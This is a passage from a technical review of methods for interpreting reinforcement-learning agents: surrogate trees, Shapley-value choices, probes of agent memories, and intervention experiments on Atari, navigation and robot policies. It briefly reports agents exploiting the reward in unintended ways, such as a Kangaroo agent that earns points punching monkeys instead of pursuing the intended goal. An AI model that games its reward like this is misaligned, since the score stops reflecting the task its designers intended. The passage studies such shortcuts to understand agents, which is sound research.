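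Sieusahai and Guzdial recognised that a tree can predict the right action for the wrong reason, so they devised a check. The surrogate for this check was a group of 100 trees. For each of 200 recorded states per game, they used Shapley values to find the tenth of sprites that mattered most to the surrogate. They tried 800 replacements of those sprites' values with values from other states, and kept the one that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in its original prediction. They then showed the altered state to the agent. The agent changed its action in 72 percent of cases on average, ranging from 41 percent in *Asterix* to 95 percent in *Ms. Pac-Man*, with 93 percent in *Pong*.

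This shows that the agent is sensitive to the altered frames, but it is weak evidence that the tree found the right variables. The study has no control that moves the same number of randomly chosen sprites, so an agent that changes its action after almost any disturbance would score highly whichever sprites the surrogate had picked. The check also counts any change of action, even one the surrogate did not predict. Sieusahai and Guzdial themselves compare the result to a correlation.

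They also note that the sprites with the highest Shapley values in two games match human intuition. That makes the explanation plausible, but it is little evidence of its faithfulness.

The 2025 benchmark by Kohler and colleagues is much larger. They used DAgger and its variants to fit roughly 40,000 small policies to existing neural networks, including about 400 for Atari games. The small policies were linear rules, ordinary decision trees, trees that can combine variables in a single test, and very small neural networks. The Atari networks came from a public collection of agents that play from images, while the small policies fitted to them received OCAtari's object coordinates. These small policies are therefore surrogates written in variables that the original networks never received.

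On simple control tasks, the students almost always earned as much reward as their teachers. On Atari games they earned less than their teachers on average, though trees tended to do better than the other kinds of student. Some small policies solved *Pong*, which OCAtari describes with 20 numbers, but none solved *Seaquest*, which needs 180.

The benchmark measures reward, program size and the time needed to compute an action. It does not measure how often student and teacher choose the same action, so it shows which small policies play well but not which ones describe their teachers.

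### Imitating an agent or being one

Some agents take object coordinates as input, so a decision tree that uses those coordinates refers to variables the agent receives. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built such agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

A SCoBot first turns the frame into a list of objects. The experiments used OCAtari for this step instead of a trained detector. The SCoBot then computes relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER converts the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game. In nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as or better than networks that played from images.

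The tree chooses the finished SCoBot's actions, so it describes that agent exactly. It may describe the small network from which VIPER extracted it less exactly. It does not describe a different agent that learned the same game from pixels. Two agents can reach the same score using different cues, so a claim about the pixel agent needs evidence from that agent.

The same care applies to INTERPRETER, whose finished programs run on object coordinates. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat their teachers in six of eight Atari games. Reading such a program shows how the program plays, but how much it explains about the teacher depends on what input the teacher received and how often the two choose the same action.

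### Credit for a variable that the model ignores

Using importance scores can seem more cautious than using trees, because the scores divide credit among the variables instead of picking one. The Shapley value does this by adding the variables one at a time. Because a model cannot run with inputs missing, an analyst must choose what to substitute for the variables not yet added, and there are two common ways to do so.

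The conditional score fills the gap with values that are typical given the known variables. The interventional score draws the missing values from their overall distribution and ignores what the known variables suggest about them. For a model f, a set S of known variables and their values x_S, the two versions of the model's expected output are

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with X_rest drawn independently of x_S

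The two are equal when the variables are independent, but the results can differ greatly when the variables are correlated. For example, the model f = x₁ returns its first input and ignores its second, x₂. If the two inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the best guess for x₁ given x₂ is ρx₂.

| Known variables | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
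| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ only | ρx₂ | 0 |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

Averaged over the two orders in which the variables can join, the conditional score gives

credit for x₂ = ½(ρx₂ − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = ρx₂/2

credit for x₁ = ½(x₁ − 0) + ½(x₁ − ρx₂) = x₁ − ρx₂/2

If ρ = 0.99 and both variables equal 1, x₁ gets a credit of 0.505 and x₂ gets 0.495, even though the model never uses x₂. Averaging over many cases still gives similar scores, with a mean absolute credit of 0.41 for x₁ and 0.39 for x₂. The interventional score gives x₁ its full value and x₂ zero.

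Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the data and being true to the model. The conditional score is true to the data, because someone who knows only x₂ can predict the output well, and the score doesn't depend on how the model would respond to combinations that don't occur. The interventional score is true to the model, since an input that the model ignores gets a score of zero. But computing it requires running the model on unlikely combinations, such as a ball at the top of the screen with the opponent's paddle at the bottom, and training may have left the model's response to these close to arbitrary.

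The interventional score is the better choice for claims about what the policy responds to, because the conditional score can assign importance to an input the policy doesn't use. The conditional score supports only the claim that a variable predicts the action.

This advice assumes that the variable is one of the model's inputs. In the icy floor example, let x₁ be the shine and x₂ the amount of ice. The robot's policy has no input for ice, so an analyst cannot insert a different value. The analyst could define the interventional score as zero, but the same rule would give the ball's height in Pong a score of zero for every agent that plays from images. The score would then be zero both for variables the agent reads from the screen and for variables it ignores.

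The conditional score can still be computed, because it needs only the log. If the log contains ice but omits shine, which is the true cause, ice no longer shares the credit. It receives all of ρx₂, or 0.99 in the example, which is twice as much as before.

Fitting a surrogate first does not solve this. The best surrogate that uses only ice is g = ρx₂, which accounts for ρ², or 98 percent, of the variation in the robot's output. Since ice is an input to g, the interventional score is well defined, and it is again 0.99 for ice. That score correctly describes the surrogate, which does use ice. Exact Shapley values for a decision tree have the same limit, because they describe the tree rather than the robot's policy.

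A third option is to change the variable in the simulator, render a new image and give that image to the agent. For an agent without memory, rendering and acting together form a function of the simulator's state, so every simulator variable becomes an input to that function. JAXtari makes this practical because researchers can edit a game's variables between steps and render the frame from the edited values. The score still depends on whether the simulator draws added ice as shiny, as it does in any experiment on "the ice".

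### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996.

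The researchers found this correlation by chance, when they read a SCoBot's decision path and saw that it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles, largely ignoring the ball. They suggest that it relies on this distance because the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal of the ball's height.

Fidelity could hardly have revealed whether the policy relied on the ball or the opponent's paddle. Suppose their heights were jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.996. A policy that moves up whenever the ball is above the middle would agree with a tree that applies the same rule to the paddle in a fraction 1 − arccos(0.996)/π of cases, or about 97 percent. Sieusahai and Guzdial's tree for Pong disagreed with its agent 10 percent of the time, and errors of that size easily hide the 3 percent of cases in which the two rules choose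 different actions.

Importance maps show which parts of an image most affect a network's output, but not how the network uses them. For the agents that play from pixels, the maps highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. The same highlights would appear whether the agent was watching the ball and aiming past the opponent or using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was.

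Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent from both the SCoBots and the networks that play from images, though it still returned the ball. Agents of both types that had beaten the opponent comfortably dropped to the level of random play.

Agents can play well without seeing the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' object list and retrained them, the new agents averaged 17.5 points on the normal game, compared with 17.2 for the original SCoBots. They could also play when the opponent was hidden. Agents that received extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball also learned to win without relying on the opponent. The cue an agent uses therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on the game.

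The hidden-opponent test has a weakness when agents play from pixels. A Pong screen with only one paddle is unlike the images from training, and networks can fail on unfamiliar images for reasons unrelated to the missing object. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that colouring the agent's boxer red in *Boxing*, with the rules unchanged, lowered the average score of an agent trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, from 99 to −1. The collapse after hiding the paddle could therefore come from the unfamiliar image alone.

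A version with a stationary opponent avoids much of this problem. Blüml and colleagues find the byte that holds the ball's horizontal speed and use it to tell when the ball is moving towards the agent. During that time they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the ball heads back. Both paddles and the ball remain visible and keep their usual colours. This breaks the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle while the agent has to get into position.

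| Agent | Normal opponent | Stationary opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The table lists different learning algorithms, all applied to images. A score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first side to reach 21 wins. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly when the opponent was stationary. People who had practised the normal version improved after the same change, so the game had not become harder.

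These results support the claim that the five agents depend on the opponent's paddle, but they do not show that the agents ignore the ball. An agent that used both objects equally would also fail when the opponent stopped far from the ball's height. Suppose an agent aims halfway between the ball's height and the opponent's. In normal play the two heights are nearly the same, so the agent does well. If the opponent has stopped 60 pixels away from the ball's height, the agent's aim is off by 30 pixels, and its 16-pixel-tall paddle misses the ball.

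Although each object looks normal, the scene is still somewhat unfamiliar because, in training, the ball rarely approached the agent while the opponent stood still at a different height. Keeping the opponent still rules out missing or recoloured objects as an explanation, but it does not show how the network combines the objects it sees.

IMPALA is an exception. Its score fell only from 9 to 6, and the 95 percent intervals (7 to 11 and 1 to 10) overlap. Blüml and colleagues suspect that its training method helps, but they did not test this. The claim that Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle is therefore too broad and has to be checked for each agent.

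The INTERPRETER program for Pong allows a cleaner test because a person can edit its rules. One of its six conditions uses the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced that height with the ball's and changed nothing else. The edited program did as well as the original in the normal game and avoided the original's drop in performance against the stationary opponent. One therefore could not tell from the reward in normal play which variable the rule used, but the substitution established that using the opponent's height caused the program's drop. A network trained on pixels has no line of code where one could make the same substitution.

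### Modified Atari games after Pong

Because the Pong result might have been a quirk of one game with an unusually predictable opponent, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 modified versions of 17 games. They chose 15 of the modifications, one per game, for a study with about 130 people, who practised the original game before trying the new version. People improved in 13 games and did worse in two. Most agents' scores fell in most games, and even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

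Some of these failures show a limit of trees over object positions. Recolouring the boxer moves nothing, so a tree that uses only positions would predict the same actions as before, but the agent stopped winning. The tree might have had high fidelity in ordinary games, where the colour never changed, and still be wrong about what the agent needs in order to act. Adding colour to the tree's variables would not have helped, because a variable that is constant throughout the log can't separate one action from another.

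Agents that received objects as input coped much better with new colours. In the same *Boxing* test, the score of an agent that received masks marking the objects' locations fell only from 94 to 80. But changes to gameplay still hurt these agents' performance considerably in most cases. An agent that receives objects by name may also rely on the wrong one, as the SCoBot in *Pong* did.

Delfosse and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with JAXtari. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on modified versions without further training. Scores fell under most modifications, including ones that made the game easier. In several games, agents that play from pixels failed when the objects looked different but the gameplay was the same.

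A lower score still needs interpretation, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy. In *Kangaroo*, for example, the player is meant to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but agents earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The agent had lost its source of points, so the zero shows what it had learned to pursue, but not whether it had been tracking the monkeys' positions or some other feature of the screen.

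## Variables that no sensor reports but the agent's memory may hold

The Pong trees used variables describing objects that the agent could see on the screen. But a robot hand may have no sensor for the weight of the cube it holds, and a robot without a camera gets no direct reading of the walls around it.

An agent that infers such a variable from its history has to store the result in its memory. In most of the agents below, the memory is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent neural network that carries information from one step to the next.

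To probe a memory, the analyst records its activations Z and the variable's true value Y at each step, trains a probe to predict Y from Z on some episodes, and tests it on others. The test episodes must be separate because a variable such as friction often stays constant for a whole episode, so the probe could otherwise succeed just by recognising the episode. If the probe predicts Y better than the best guess without Z, the history contained evidence about Y and the memory kept some of it, though the policy may not use it.

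### What counted as knowledge in Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known early example. Its agents played Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. They received images of 84 by 84 pixels as input and won more often than strong human players.

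Jaderberg and colleagues credited an agent with "knowledge" of a feature if a linear probe could accurately predict that feature from the agent's memory. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. This gave 200 features. The game engine supplied the answers for 4.5 million game situations.

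Each probe's score is how often it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so chance is 50 percent. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped and were lying away from their bases scored 91 percent on the main agent and 70 percent on a simpler agent trained against copies of itself.

This definition of knowledge is loose because it sets no threshold for "accurately" and doesn't distinguish features the agent had to work out from features the game displays. Players can see the status of the flags on the screen. Jaderberg and colleagues traced which pixels affected a unit in the agent's memory that indicated whether an opponent was holding a flag. The unit was sensitive at first to the pixels showing the flag carrier and then, after the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, to the pixels of the status display. Part of this "knowledge" may therefore have come from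 reading the display.

Questions about the future have a different weakness, because their answers depend partly on the agent's own next moves. For example, a probe can predict whether the agent will soon be in the opponents' base from the agent's current direction of travel.

Correct answers to questions about the past are better evidence of memory, since the current image may not show whether a teammate was in view a moment ago. Jaderberg and colleagues found that their agent's memory encoded features of the past particularly well. They also probed an untrained network, which shows how much a probe can recover when random weights process the images.

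### Comparing memory with the current observation

The same difficulty is more obvious when the observations are numbers. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated humanoids to play two against two. Each player's observations determine the exact positions of the ball and goals and include the positions of the other players' hands, feet and pelvis, so a probe that finds the ball's position in a player's memory has only found information the player was given as input.

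Other players' next actions are harder to observe. Liu and colleagues report that teams play better when their members are better at predicting what opponents and teammates will do. But a teammate's present position and velocity are already good predictors of where they will be a second later, so a probe on the agent's memory may predict this well even if the memory contributed nothing.

An analyst can test whether an agent's memory holds a variable that no sensor reports by fitting several probes to that variable, some on the raw observation and some on the memory. A linear probe can only add up its inputs with fixed weights, while a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can combine them in more complicated ways.

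| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear probes do equally well on the observation and the memory | The memory adds nothing about the variable |
| A nonlinear probe does better on the memory | The memory holds information from earlier steps |
| On the memory, a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one | The information is there, but later layers would have to compute more to extract it |
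| A linear probe does better on the memory, but nonlinear probes do equally well on both | The network has put information from the observation into a more convenient form |

The last row shows why a linear probe on the raw observation is too weak a baseline. Such a probe can hardly locate a ball from pixels, so almost any trained memory would beat it.

For the icy-floor robot that remembers slipping, comparing a probe on memory with a probe on the image alone can greatly change how the analyst interprets a result. Suppose the robot's memory records both shine and slips, and the analyst trains new probes in each building. On the original floors, the memory probe identifies ice 92 percent of the time, but the image probe reaches 90 percent. In the building with polished floors, the memory probe reaches 88 percent and the image probe only 65 percent. The analyst learns more from the second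 building, even though the robot is the same, because it is harder to tell from the image there whether the floor is icy.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much each object influences the players by moving it to a random place on the pitch and recording how much a player's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed these probabilities 40 times as much as moving the teammate. By the end of training, the ratio was below five. The measurements come from the first step of a game, with the memory in a random state, so they show how players respond to what they currently observe, but not how remembered information affects them.

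### Collisions, shortcuts and maps in blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, using agents that observe almost nothing. They trained the agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. It has no camera or sense of touch. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop.

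The agents reached the goal 95 percent of the time in houses they had never encountered. Wijmans and colleagues also scored path efficiency, which is zero for a failed run and otherwise the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The agents averaged 62.9 percent, compared with 46 percent for a hand-written program that follows walls and was always told the better way around an obstacle.

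The agents spent most of their time close to walls, which suggested that they could detect collisions. A linear probe on the memory identified collisions with 98 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. Wijmans and colleagues then picked the 10 most useful of the memory's 3,072 units, and a probe on those alone reached 96 percent. The activations of these units formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for free forward moves and one for each direction of turning.

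A forward command normally moves the agent 25 centimetres, so an unusual movement means that something was in the way. One observation cannot show this, but two in a row usually can. A linear probe on the two raw positions would still struggle to detect blocked moves. Free moves can go in any direction, so if they are drawn as arrows from a common starting point, their tips lie on a circle, while a fully blocked move ends at the centre. No straight line separates the centre from every point on the circle. A linear probe on the agent's memory can detect blocked moves because the network has already computed whether the move was blocked.

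Finding the way through a house requires a much longer memory. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the trained agent's memory to the latest observation, it almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

To find out what this longer memory contains, Wijmans and colleagues transplanted it from one agent to another. The first agent travelled from a start to a target in an unfamiliar house. A second agent of the same design, trained to make such trips with a borrowed memory, then began at the same start with the first agent's final memory instead of an empty one. Its path efficiency was 85.0 percent, compared with the first agent's 62.9 percent, and it cut out detours that the first agent had made. The borrowed memory helped equally on the way back from target to start, so it contained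 more than a list of moves to repeat.

In one control, the second agent started with an empty memory. In another, it received the memory of an untrained network that had been led along the same route. Both scored about 72 percent, roughly 13 points below the agent with the trained memory. About 9 of the 22 points gained therefore cannot come from what the first agent remembered.

The transplant is in effect an elaborate probe that uses a whole agent to read the memory. It shows that the memory holds enough information about the house to guide a network trained to use it, but not whether the first agent used that information on its own trip.

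Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area that was open in both the drawn and true plans by the area that was open in either. Scores averaged 32.5 percent for the memories of trained agents and 12.5 percent for those of untrained agents. Some of the detail comes from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder drew a second wall parallel to it, because houses often have corridors. Wijmans and colleagues therefore call the memory necessary but not sufficient for these maps.

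The memory also leaves out some information. Other decoders estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and they were less accurate for detours that looped back on themselves.

Results from one agent may not carry over to another that does the same task. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates reached every goal there and none in new houses, and it did not follow walls. It had learned the routes in its weights, so it did not need to record collisions in memory. Wijmans and colleagues also found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, although those agents receive strictly more information than agents without one. The researchers suspect that a camera allows simpler solutions.

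### A robot hand that finds out about its cube

When a hidden variable stays fixed for a whole episode, an analyst can watch the agent's memory acquire it. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a policy for a five-fingered hand in a simulator that kept randomizing the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and many other physical quantities. The policy received the positions of the fingertips and the cube but none of these quantities.

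Akkaya and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to predict from the agent's memory whether a quantity was above or below its average. At the start of an episode the probes were close to chance, as expected, because the hand had not yet done anything that could reveal the answer. The start therefore serves as a control within the same network. Accuracy for the cube's size rose above 80 percent within seconds, but accuracy for the mass of the Rubik's cube stayed between 50 and 60 percent.

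The figure for mass is low even though the cube's mass varied widely, from 36 to 158 grams, while its width varied only from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the memory stores what matters for the task, and that mass matters less than size for turning a face. They point out that another policy, trained to rotate a plain block, stored more about mass. That policy tosses the block, so it has to apply the right force.

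Tossing a block reveals its weight better than turning a cube slowly does. Mass could be missing from the Rubik's cube policy's memory because it is unimportant or because the history contains little evidence of it. A probe trained on the full sequence of observations and actions would help distinguish these explanations. If it could predict the mass well, the memory must have discarded the information.

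Probe accuracy was also higher for policies trained on more varied physics. Across four versions of the block policy, ordered from least to most varied training, accuracy for size after 4.8 seconds was 68, 75, 79 and 83 percent. Training time also increased across at least the first three, so variety may not be the only cause.

Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the policy in simulation while it flipped the cube over 50 times. In undisturbed trials the first flip took longest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster. After the 10th and 30th flips they made one of three changes:

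- **Erasing the memory.** The next flip took longer, and the policy then recovered its speed. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a trial, because the cube was already sitting well in the hand.
- **Changing the physics.** Flips slowed down again, and the hand failed more often than after an erased memory. It was probably still acting on what it had inferred about the old physics.
- **Disabling a random joint.** Failures jumped and then became rarer, but the policy never quite caught up with one that had had a disabled joint from the start.

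These tests show that the policy depends on its memory and adapts to new physics, but not which variable it adapts to. Erasing the memory removes everything in it, including whatever the policy had stored about the hand's current grip, so a slower flip afterward does not show that the policy had been using the cube's size.

### From one variable to a belief

A probe that answers "larger" or "smaller" tests only a small part of what a belief state contains. To test for more, researchers can estimate the mutual information between the memory and the belief, or between the memory and the hidden variable. For the variable Y, a probe that outputs probabilities q(Y | Z) gives a lower bound:

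I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log₂ q(Y | Z)]

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the memory. The last term is the probe's average penalty, which is large when the probe gives the true value of Y a low probability.

Akkaya and colleagues divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins and trained a probe to give a probability for each. Guessing among eight bins leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty in the probe's output fell by about 0.9 bits in under 5 seconds of simulated time and later levelled off at around 2 bits, equivalent to narrowing eight bins to four.

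This is some evidence that the memory narrows down the size as a belief would. However, the figure measures the probe's confidence, so it matches the information in the memory only if the probe's probabilities are accurate. A probe that was confidently wrong would also show low uncertainty.

Akkaya and colleagues take the levelling-off as a sign that the policy stores only what it needs, but the history may not reveal the size any more precisely. They also trained the probe only on memories from 4.8 seconds into an episode, so it might miss information that the network stores differently later. To show that a memory tracks the belief state, a researcher would have to compute the correct belief from the same history and check that the two agree, including when the correct belief is uncertain or mistaken.

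### Training a memory to hold what the simulator knows

The agents described so far were not explicitly trained to store the variables that researchers later found in their memories. Many engineers encourage this deliberately through privileged training, which uses the simulator's true state to train a policy that will have to work without it. Often, a student policy learns to copy a teacher that has access to the true state.

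In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues used this method for a four-legged robot that walks without cameras. The teacher received the exact shape of the ground and the robot's contacts with it, while the student received only a history of readings from its joints and a motion sensor. The student's network processed a long stretch of this history at once instead of using a recurrent memory. When Lee and colleagues trained such a policy directly on the reward, it did not learn to walk in a reasonable time.

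The trained student walked through mud, snow and running water, none of which were in the simulator. When a step 16.8 centimetres high trapped a front foot, the robot lifted the foot over it, a response nobody had programmed. Its front feet normally rise about 13 centimetres, but after being trapped they rose as high as 22.5 centimetres.

The behaviour supports the claim that the joint readings produced by a blocked leg lead to a higher lift. This is a weaker claim than saying that the robot "notices the step". The robot also reacted when an obstacle hit the middle of its shin, so the trigger is broader than contact between a foot and a step. A researcher would have to probe the network to find out whether it represents the step's height or shape.

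Another version of privileged training needs no teacher. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, describe a method called SWAQ, which trains a walking policy and its memory in one stage. During training, a decoder attached to the memory has to reconstruct the robot's velocity, a noise-free copy of its next sensor readings and the heights of 54 points on the ground nearby. The method adds the reconstruction error to the usual reinforcement-learning loss:

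L = L_RL + λ · ‖W(y − ŷ)‖²

Here y is the vector of true values from the simulator, ŷ is its reconstruction, W is a set of scaling factors, and λ is the weight of the added term. Because the decoder reads the memory, training to reduce the error changes what the memory stores. The engineers remove the decoder before deploying the robot, and the policy never receives the reconstructed values as inputs.

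Pan and colleagues compared SWAQ with DreamWaQ, an earlier method that feeds its estimates to the policy. The simulator made the terrain more difficult as a policy improved, and SWAQ reached an average difficulty of 5.5, against 4.8 for DreamWaQ and 5.9 for a policy given terrain information. DreamWaQ followed the commanded speed more closely than SWAQ did. Removing both the robot's own state and the terrain from the reconstruction reduced performance more than removing either one alone.

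The decoder can also be used to follow an inference over time. Before a humanoid robot touched the first stair, the reconstructed ground was almost flat. At contact, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The reconstructed slope overshot to more than 0.5 within half a second, then approached the true value once the robot had a foot on the first stair.

The reconstruction of stairs was too smooth because a decoder trained on squared error learns to output the average of the possible ground heights. If a 10-centimetre step is equally likely to begin at either of two places, the estimate with the lowest expected error for the ground between them is 5 centimetres, which is wrong in both cases. The loss therefore trains the memory to hold the average of a belief, which leaves out how uncertain the belief is.

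### Probing the layers between memory and action

A memory can hold information that later layers drop before they produce an action. Pan and colleagues therefore fitted linear probes to successive layers of the trained humanoid policy, up to the last one before the action. One set of probes predicted the true values, and another predicted the network's own reconstructions. The table gives the results for that last layer as R², the share of variation that the probe predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

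| Quantity | True value | Network's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ground heights (54 points) | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Velocity of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The activations thus match the network's estimate of the ground better than they match the ground itself. "It lifts its feet when its estimate of the slope is high" may fit the policy better than a description that mentions the true slope, much as "it slows when it believes there is ice" fitted the robot that remembers slipping.

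Some of the difference was to be expected, however, because the decoder computes the reconstruction from the same memory that feeds these layers, and a smooth surface is easier to predict than one with sharp edges. The more informative result is that the estimate is still present in layers that the reconstruction loss does not train directly.

Two comparisons would strengthen the result. The first is a probe on the current sensor readings, which include the tilt of the robot's body. A robot on a slope is often tilted, so part of the 0.66 for the true slope might need no memory. The second is the same set of probes on a policy trained without the added loss. Pan and colleagues report layerwise probes only for policies trained with that loss, so their probes do not show how much a policy would learn about the ground from the reward alone.

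### What recoverability says about reward

Pan and colleagues also proved a bound that connects reconstruction error to reward. Let J_priv be the best return available to a policy that sees the current observation and the privileged variables, and J_mem the best return available to one that sees the current observation and the memory. Then

J_priv − J_mem ≤ [2 · r_max · L / (1 − γ)²] · √(C · ε)

Here ε is the average squared reconstruction error in the training data, and r_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. The discount factor γ, just below 1, sets how much future rewards count. L limits how sharply the privileged policy's action probabilities change with the privileged variables. C limits how much more common any situation is under the privileged policy than in the training data.

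The proof gives the privileged policy the reconstructed values in place of the true ones. In the situations this policy meets, the average squared error is at most C · ε, so the average error is at most √(C · ε). The action probabilities therefore shift by at most L · √(C · ε) on average. The remaining factors convert this shift into the largest loss of return it could cause over time.

The bound is very loose in practice. Since every reward lies between −r_max and r_max, two returns cannot differ by more than 2 · r_max / (1 − γ). The bound improves on this limit only when L · √(C · ε) is smaller than 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, a common choice, this means the bound helps only if the action probabilities can shift by no more than 1 percent on average.

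It also works in only one direction, since a policy loses nothing by failing to recover variables that do not matter. As Pan and colleagues note, the bound does not guarantee the performance of any trained policy, because it compares the best policies of each type.

### Reward without the task's hidden state

A successful agent may thus have learned very little about a hidden variable. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured how often this happens in small artificial tasks. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves to a new state whenever it receives a symbol. The agent chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and the environment picks one at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It earns a reward only if the machine finishes in a state that counts as success.

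In the parity task, for example, the agent succeeds if the sequence contains an even number of 1s. The symbols so far always determine the state, so an agent with perfect memory would never be uncertain about it. Allchin therefore distinguishes tracking this state from belief tracking. The test is whether the agent learns to compute and remember the state.

Since the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible success rate and express the agent's result as a fraction of it. This prevents the common mistake of taking a chance-level score as evidence of learning. On parity, random play earns 67 percent of the best possible score. A weak learning method stayed at exactly that level, and a probe found almost nothing about the state.

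Allchin then used a stronger method, PPO, on 153 randomly generated automata. The same type of network could predict the state when trained on it directly, so any failure was due to learning, not capacity. The probe was scored on a linear scale from 0, for doing no better than always guessing the most common state, to 1, for always being right. Allchin counted the state as recovered if the average score was at least 0.5, and reward as good if it was at least 85 percent of the best possible.

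| Type of automaton | Number tested | State not recovered | State recovered, poor reward | State recovered, good reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. An automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd is an example, because a 1 always switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. An agent solving this task therefore has to track parity through the whole sequence. If the task were only to check whether the sequence ends in 0, each new symbol would make all the earlier ones irrelevant.

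Allchin suggests that the reward gives agents too little to learn from in permutation automata. On parity, one random symbol after the agent's choice makes even and odd totals equally likely. Unless the agent already adjusts its later choices to the state, its reward then doesn't depend on whether the earlier choice was good.

A nonlinear probe recovered the state in only 3 of the 106 failures, so the limits of a linear probe do not explain most of them. Most of the agents in these failures also performed poorly. Their median score was 48 percent of the best possible, and only 2 of the 106 reached 85 percent. In these tasks, high reward was therefore evidence that an agent encoded the state, but not proof.

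Adding a loss that trains the memory to predict the true state helped most where training on reward alone worked least well. Allchin tested this on automata that read the symbols as a binary number and track its remainder after division by k. With k = 2 or 3, the added loss made almost no difference to reward. With k = 11, PPO alone reached 46 percent of the best possible score, and the added loss raised this to 89 percent.

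The opposite failure occurred in a task where the sequence had to end in 1000. The probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common state, so the agent's memory contained most of what it needed to play well. But the agent earned only 41 percent of the best possible score.

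## Experiments that show which variable drives the action

Probes alone cannot show what an agent's actions depend on, as Allchin's last task illustrates. For that, a researcher has to intervene.

### Four things to change

One option is to change the world and let the simulator render the result. In the building with the original floors, the shine-following robot slows on 10 percent of dry floors, and freezing them all would raise that share to 90 percent. This would show that ice affects the robot's speed in that building, but not whether it does so through shine, slipping or something else that changes with the ice. In the building with polished floors, the same experiment would raise the share only from 60 to 90 percent. If freezing the floors in a building did not change the robot's speed at all, either the robot responds to none of the signals that ice produces there, or two effects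 cancel out.

The researcher can also change the observation without changing the world, for example by drawing shine on the image of a dry floor. If the robot slows, the look of the floor is enough to slow it, even without ice. If the robot acts the same, it does not need that cue in that situation, though it may use it when other cues are missing. Hiding the opponent in Pong was an experiment of this type, since the opponent still returned the ball.

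A third experiment changes the world but holds the whole history fixed. The simulator lowers the friction while the robot receives exactly the observations it would have received anyway. Since the policy acts only on the history, its current action probabilities cannot change. This result is known in advance, so it doesn't show what this particular policy tracks. The experiment is still a useful check, because if the action changes while the policy's random numbers are held constant, the researcher's list of inputs is incomplete. Since friction cannot affect the action directly, any effect of ice in the other experiments must have reached the policy through a signal. If the researcher then lets the simulation continue, the foot may slip, and the robot's speed can differ only from that moment on.

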